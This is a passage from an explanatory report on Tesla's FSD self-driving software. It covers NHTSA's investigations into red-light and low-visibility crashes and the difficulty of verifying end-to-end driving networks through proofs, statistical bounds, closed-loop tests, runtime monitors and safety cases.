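- any warnings, and the driver's own steering, braking and acceleration

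NHTSA also asked for the software version in each incident, Tesla's tests and later changes, Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and the number of miles driven with FSD engaged each month. Calculating a failure rate from the 80 reports requires that mileage. Even then the rate would be rough, because many drivers who brake in time never file a complaint and some complaints may be mistaken.

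Tesla's response to NHTSA's information request was due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could check about 300 a day. It also complained that it was answering three large requests at once. NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). On 20 February, it gave Tesla until 9 March to provide vehicle logs, crash-recorder data and video. In March, it extended the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April (NHTSA) and for the last of the crash timelines to 17 April (NHTSA).

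Sina reported that PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation on 2 September 2026 and had not led to a recall. NHTSA can close such a case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, and it must upgrade the case before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. After almost a year, the investigation had established that cars using FSD entered intersections on red and crashed, but NHTSA had not published a finding on why.

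### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation into crashes in poor visibility is further along. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024)). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes but no further deaths.

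FSD relies entirely on cameras, and in 2021 Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when their visibility is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software warned the driver only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla has since developed an update that, by its own analysis, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

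The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Any statistic that depends on Tesla finding its own crashes is therefore less reliable, perhaps including the safety figures it publishes. NHTSA is separately examining whether Tesla reports crashes completely and on time.

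The fatal crash should not count against version 12. It happened on 28 November 2023, almost two months before the first customers outside Tesla received that version, so the car was presumably running version 11. The versions involved in the other eight crashes are not public. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the version in each crash and for monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term that Tesla often uses in its internal documents and that Musk's passenger used about traffic lights during the livestream.

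Tesla's answers may not become public. The company claimed confidentiality for its entire response to an earlier follow-up question in this case, so there is no public version (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025)).

### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. It was on, but data from the car showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Pressing the accelerator changes the car's speed but doesn't necessarily switch FSD off. The evidence so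 far points to the driver's use of the accelerator as the cause, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

A database that recorded only whether FSD was engaged would group the Katy crash with one in which the software drove through a red light. Leaving out every crash in which the driver had taken control would create the opposite error, because a driver who grabs the wheel half a second before impact may be reacting to the software's mistake. Investigators therefore often use a time window. In the low-visibility case, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point from 15 seconds before the crash began. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in that time, long enough for either the driver or the software to make the decisive mistake. The window helps investigators find crashes to examine, but they still need the logs to assign a cause.

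Public crash reports often don't identify which system was on. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but not whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deadly crashes with the same uncertainty in partly redacted federal records that November. These deaths deserve investigation, but this evidence is not enough to attribute them to version 12.

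Crashes should be easier to attribute when a robotaxi has no human driver to override the software. But Tesla has also withheld the descriptions of its Austin crashes as confidential business information. By February 2026, Electrek had counted at least 14 incidents there, and the public records contained no account of what the cars had done in any of them.

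## Whether an end-to-end driver can be verified

Calling a driving system "verified" can mean that its makers have a proof, a statistical bound or a safety case. A proof, also called formal verification, shows mathematically that the system meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. A statistical bound uses test results to show, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate is below a certain level. A safety case is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which can draw on proofs, tests and engineering judgment.

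### Proving that a car stops at red

In a modular stack, engineers can directly write a rule that rejects every path across the stop line when the light for the car's lane is red and the car is behind the line. They can read this code and, in principle, prove that it always works. Machine-checked proofs already exist for a C compiler and the core of an operating system, as Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026).

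A proof that version 11's planner stops at red lights would cover only the planner. The planner's rule applies if the light is red, and a neural network determined whether it was. If the network misclassified a red light as green, the planner could follow its rule and still drive through the light.

Checks on a car's planned movements have a similar weakness. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates every position the car and its neighbours could reach in the next few moments, and accepts a command only if they cannot collide. The method assumes that errors in the measured positions and speeds stay within known limits. That is reasonable for a position, which may be off by half a metre, but reading a red light as green is not an error that can be limited in this way. To save time,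 Fan and colleagues use a neural network to approximate the calculation, so the result is no longer a strict proof.

An end-to-end network has no "red" variable to put in a rule, so the property has to be about pixels. For a car waiting at a stop line, it might be:

π(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R

Here π(x) is the acceleration the network commands and R is the set of all videos in which the light for the car's lane is red. Nobody can write down R. It includes videos of dim lights, lights half hidden behind a lorry, and red lights next to a green arrow. Deciding whether a video belongs in R is the same perception problem the network has to solve.

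Current tools can prove narrower properties of smaller networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A naive check covers both cases for every unit, which gives up to 2ⁿ combinations for n units. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method postpones many of the choices between cases and often avoids them entirely. They used it on 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. That property is easy to state because the inputs are quantities such as speed and course, not images.

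Ghalan and colleagues applied a newer method to camera images. They trained four steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, in the driving simulator CARLA. For points along each road, they took one image in clear weather and another from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

They then used bound propagation, which carries the whole range of s through the network's layers to calculate a range that must contain the steering output. The calculated range can be too wide but never too narrow, so a network that passes is guaranteed to be within the limit, though a failure may be a false alarm. A network passed if the disturbance changed its average steering by less than about 0.84 degrees. An error of that size, held for 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour, would take the car out of its lane.

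On the simulated highway, the calculation matched the test drives in all six cases where it could have failed. On a city road, it matched them in four of six. In the other two, the car drove well but the network failed the check, partly because the check allowed the fog or darkness to change from point to point along the road, which is harsher than any single drive.

The calculation also revealed weaknesses between the tested settings. One network's average steering error was 69% of the limit in full-strength fog, but slightly over the limit at 41% strength. But the car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, so an average error within the limit was evidently not enough to keep it in its lane.

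This is progress, but it is far from proving anything about FSD and red lights. The study's networks only steered, and it excluded the intersections on its city road. Elluswamy put the input to Tesla's network at about two billion pieces, and Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, say these methods do not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. Guan and colleagues likewise describe formal verification of end-to-end driving as much less developed than testing. A more realistic goal would be to take a recording of one red light and prove that the car would stay stopped however much glare was added. Tesla or an assessor would need the network's weights to do this, and the proof would cover only that recording.

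### How many clean trials a claim needs

A statistical bound needs no access to the weights. Suppose a car wrongly enters the intersection at any given red light with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it handles *n* lights without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, this probability has to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

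The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. To show that a car makes fewer than one error per 10,000 red lights, Tesla would therefore need about 30,000 red lights without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. A hundred cars each meeting 20 red lights a day could reach 30,000 in 15 days.

An error rate of one in 10,000 red lights would still be too high for unsupervised cars. At that rate, a million cars that each met 20 red lights a day would make 2,000 errors daily.

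Deaths are much rarer, so measuring how often they happen takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how much. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

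In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin saw nothing outdated in these calculations. The formula still holds, but Tesla's fleet is far larger than the 100 cars they assume. Its reported FSD total rose by roughly two billion miles between February and May 2026, or about 275 million miles every two weeks. But as with Tesla's crash statistics, people supervised nearly all of that driving.

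In supervised cars, red-light errors are easier to measure than deaths. If the software starts to enter on red and the driver stops it, Tesla can still count the attempt as a failure. For a reliable failure rate, Tesla would have to find those cases consistently, and the lights would have to be a fair sample. A commuter who passes the same 50 signals 600 times produces 30,000 trials but little evidence about other junctions. The repeated incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, suggest that some errors depend heavily on location.

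### Why an update weakens old evidence

Retraining changes the network's weights, so a new version has its own failure rate. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* notes that past driving is only certain to be relevant if nothing has changed. He prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from other evidence. Under that approach, miles driven before an update could still count as evidence afterward, but Tesla would have to justify how much weight to give them.

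Even small changes in training can affect how a network drives. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The success rate on test drives in dense traffic varied by up to 42%. In one comparison of two such networks, one tended to hit other vehicles and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

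Those networks trained on only 10 hours of simulated driving, and a network trained on millions of clips may vary less. Tesla can also test each new build on situations where earlier builds failed. That would catch the return of a known problem, such as the "slight regression" with traffic lights that Musk's passenger mentioned, but it can't rule out new ones.

### When a network learns the wrong cue

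de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give an imaginary example of a car whose camera can see a brake-warning light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can therefore predict braking very well by watching the light, but when it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts.

To test the idea, they gave networks an extra input, the expert's previous action, which usually resembles the next one. In the video game Pong, a network with this input predicted the expert's moves better than one without it but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's recent path matched the recorded driving better, but it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions, compared with 1.30 and 3.38 for a network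 without that history.

The result matters for FSD because Elluswamy's estimate of its input includes 30 seconds of history. A driver needs some history, for example to remember a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van, so removing it is not a good solution. De Haan and colleagues instead tested policies that relied on different inputs, and used the rewards those policies earned or an expert's corrections to find which inputs mattered.

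Codevilla and colleagues found a similar error at traffic lights in CARLA. In nearly every recorded moment of a car waiting at a red light, the car stays still. The network learned that a car at zero speed should not accelerate, so the car sometimes failed to move again after stopping. These failures became more common with more training data. Making the network predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

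Musk's car made the opposite error in the livestream, moving when it should have waited. Both experiments used small networks that are now years old, and neither shows what FSD learned. They do show that a network can learn a wrong rule and still have low error on recordings, and that more data of the same kind can reinforce that rule.

### Why matching human drivers is not enough

In a closed-loop test, as on a road, the network's choices change what it sees next. An open-loop test shows the network recorded scenes, which its choices cannot change, and compares its output with what the human driver did. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that such tests cannot reveal traffic violations, because the network never drives.

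A network can make many more mistakes on the road than its error rate on recorded scenes suggests. Suppose it makes one bad decision in 1,000 on recorded scenes, and a trip involves 100 decisions. If one mistake doesn't lead to others, the average is 0.1 bad decisions per trip. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into situations that the training data did not cover, and every later decision is also bad. The average is then about εT²/2, or five per trip, where ε is the error rate and T is the number of decisions. Real cars can often recover from a mistake, so the actual average is usually between these two figures.

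Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 routes in CARLA, multiplies a car's score by 0.70 each time it runs a red light, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). A car that finishes the route but runs one red light therefore scores 70, higher than the 60 given to a car that breaks no rules but gets stuck after 60% of the route. Bench2Drive also reports the share of routes without any infractions, which is more useful here.

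*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes another way of combining scores, this time during training. Xiaomi's software learned by reinforcement learning, and part of its reward was the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, each between 0 and 1. A zero on any one score therefore made the product zero. The software received the state of each traffic light as data rather than reading it from camera images. A camera-only network then learned to copy the software's driving.

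The definition of running a red light can affect test results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that about 84% happened after the car had crossed the stop line, as the light changed from green through yellow to red. The training penalised a car for touching the line on red, while CARLA also penalised a car that had crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection. Anyone who claims to have verified a car at red lights therefore has to state which definition they used.

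Tests built from real recordings come closer to what FSD's cameras capture. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and ran it in 3D reconstructions of real streets. The simulated view changed with the path the software steered, so its mistakes affected the images it received next. In AlpaSim, one of the study's three simulators, other road users only repeated their recorded movements, so they could not brake to avoid the car.

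Tesla's neural simulator could run closed-loop tests on a much larger scale. Engineers could rebuild the Palo Alto junction, change the signals and traffic, and let the network drive through thousands of variations. Guan and colleagues warn that researchers have to check separately whether such simulators produce realistic images and whether the simulated road users react realistically. If the simulator learned from the same videos as the driving network, it might also rarely generate the unusual signals that the network handles badly.

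### Do readable outputs show why the car acted?

Elluswamy answers the complaint that FSD is a black box by saying that engineers can make the network output its interpretation of the scene. If the interpretation is wrong, they have a good clue to what went wrong, but a correct one does not show that the car acted on it. Guan and colleagues make the same point about explanations in words, which may not match what produced the car's path.

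Changing a network's input is a better test of what causes its output. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues made two edited versions of each of 246 real scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. One version erased the pedestrian, and the other darkened the image to look like night. For all six driving networks they tested, darkening the image changed the planned path more on average than erasing the pedestrian did. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in about 90% of the darkened images, so the pedestrian was usually still detectable after darkening.

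In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. Putting the pedestrian back produced a genuine avoiding move in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. This was an open-loop test of plans lasting 2.5 seconds, so a moving car might have reacted later. A careful driver might also slow down at night. Even so, a network could correctly label a pedestrian while its plan hardly depended on them.

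Engineers could apply the same method to a traffic light by replaying the livestream junction with the arrow blacked out. They could also change the network's internal reading of the light from red to green and see whether the car's action changed to match. If Elluswamy is right that these outputs now work like reasoning traces, that change should affect the driving.

### A separate monitor at the stop line

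A runtime monitor checks each action while the car is driving and can override it. Bansal and colleagues build on the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex system that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers can. In their version, if the planned action breaks a safety constraint, the complex system has to plan again within that constraint. If the new plan also fails, the monitor uses its own safe action. They prove that the resulting action always satisfies the constraint, provided that the monitor's check is correct and a safe action is always available.

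For red lights, the monitor would need the planned path, the position of the stop line and the colour of the light for the car's lane. It would reject any path that crossed the line on red. If the car was stationary, as Musk's was, the monitor could keep the brakes on. A moving car has to start braking early enough to stop before the line. At 15 metres per second, with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes respond.

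The monitor still has to detect that the light is red. If it relies on the driving network for the colour, it will make the same mistakes. A second camera network trained separately would help only to the extent that it fails in different situations. Suppose the driving network would enter on red once in 10,000 lights and the monitor misses one red light in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both fail once in 10 million lights. If the monitor misses half of the lights the driving network gets wrong, perhaps because the same glare affects both, they both fail once in 20,000.

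Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem for obstacles by using lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height. The guarantee doesn't cover what the obstacle is, and distance readings don't show a traffic light's colour. A radio message from the traffic light would be more independent, but only some intersections send one.

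Monitors can also intervene when they shouldn't. A car that brakes suddenly at a green light may be hit from behind, and Guan and colleagues note that an overcautious monitor can leave a car stuck. They want developers to report how often a monitor intervenes and how this affects the car's progress, since a good safety record may otherwise hide a poor driving network.

### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

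Amnon Shashua, who runs the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that end-to-end learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-driving car. The experiments on misleading cues support his claim that it is not sufficient, at least for learning by imitation alone. Waymo's system is evidence that it is not necessary, because it combines learned models in separate modules with independent checks on their output.

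Elluswamy would reply that hand-designed interfaces lose information, and some evidence supports this too. Codevilla and colleagues noted that systems that explicitly read traffic lights should avoid the problem of cars staying stopped, but found that those systems drove worse overall in their tests. If such a system fails to detect an object, the planner also cannot recover it. Neither argument rules out adding a separate monitor to an end-to-end driver, which would keep most of the benefits Elluswamy wants and give engineers one rule they can inspect.

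Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, is more concerned with the evidence than the design. Ghalan and colleagues cite his and Michael Wagner's 2018 argument that road testing alone cannot provide enough confidence to deploy automated vehicles. A safety case is meant to provide the rest. Waymo has published its approach to safety cases, and several standards describe what one should cover. ISO 26262 deals with parts that malfunction, and ISO 21448 with hazards that remain when every part works as designed. The livestream error probably falls under ISO 21448, since nothing suggests that a camera or computer broke. Ghalan and colleagues observe that all of these standards rely on engineers listing the ways a system can fail, which is hardest for the end-to-end networks that drive best.

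US federal law does not require Tesla to produce such a case before it sells a car or sends out an update. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but include no driving test for software. NHTSA can check the certification, investigate defects and seek a recall, mostly after the cars are on the road. In European countries, a carmaker must present its evidence to an authority and have the vehicle type approved before selling it.
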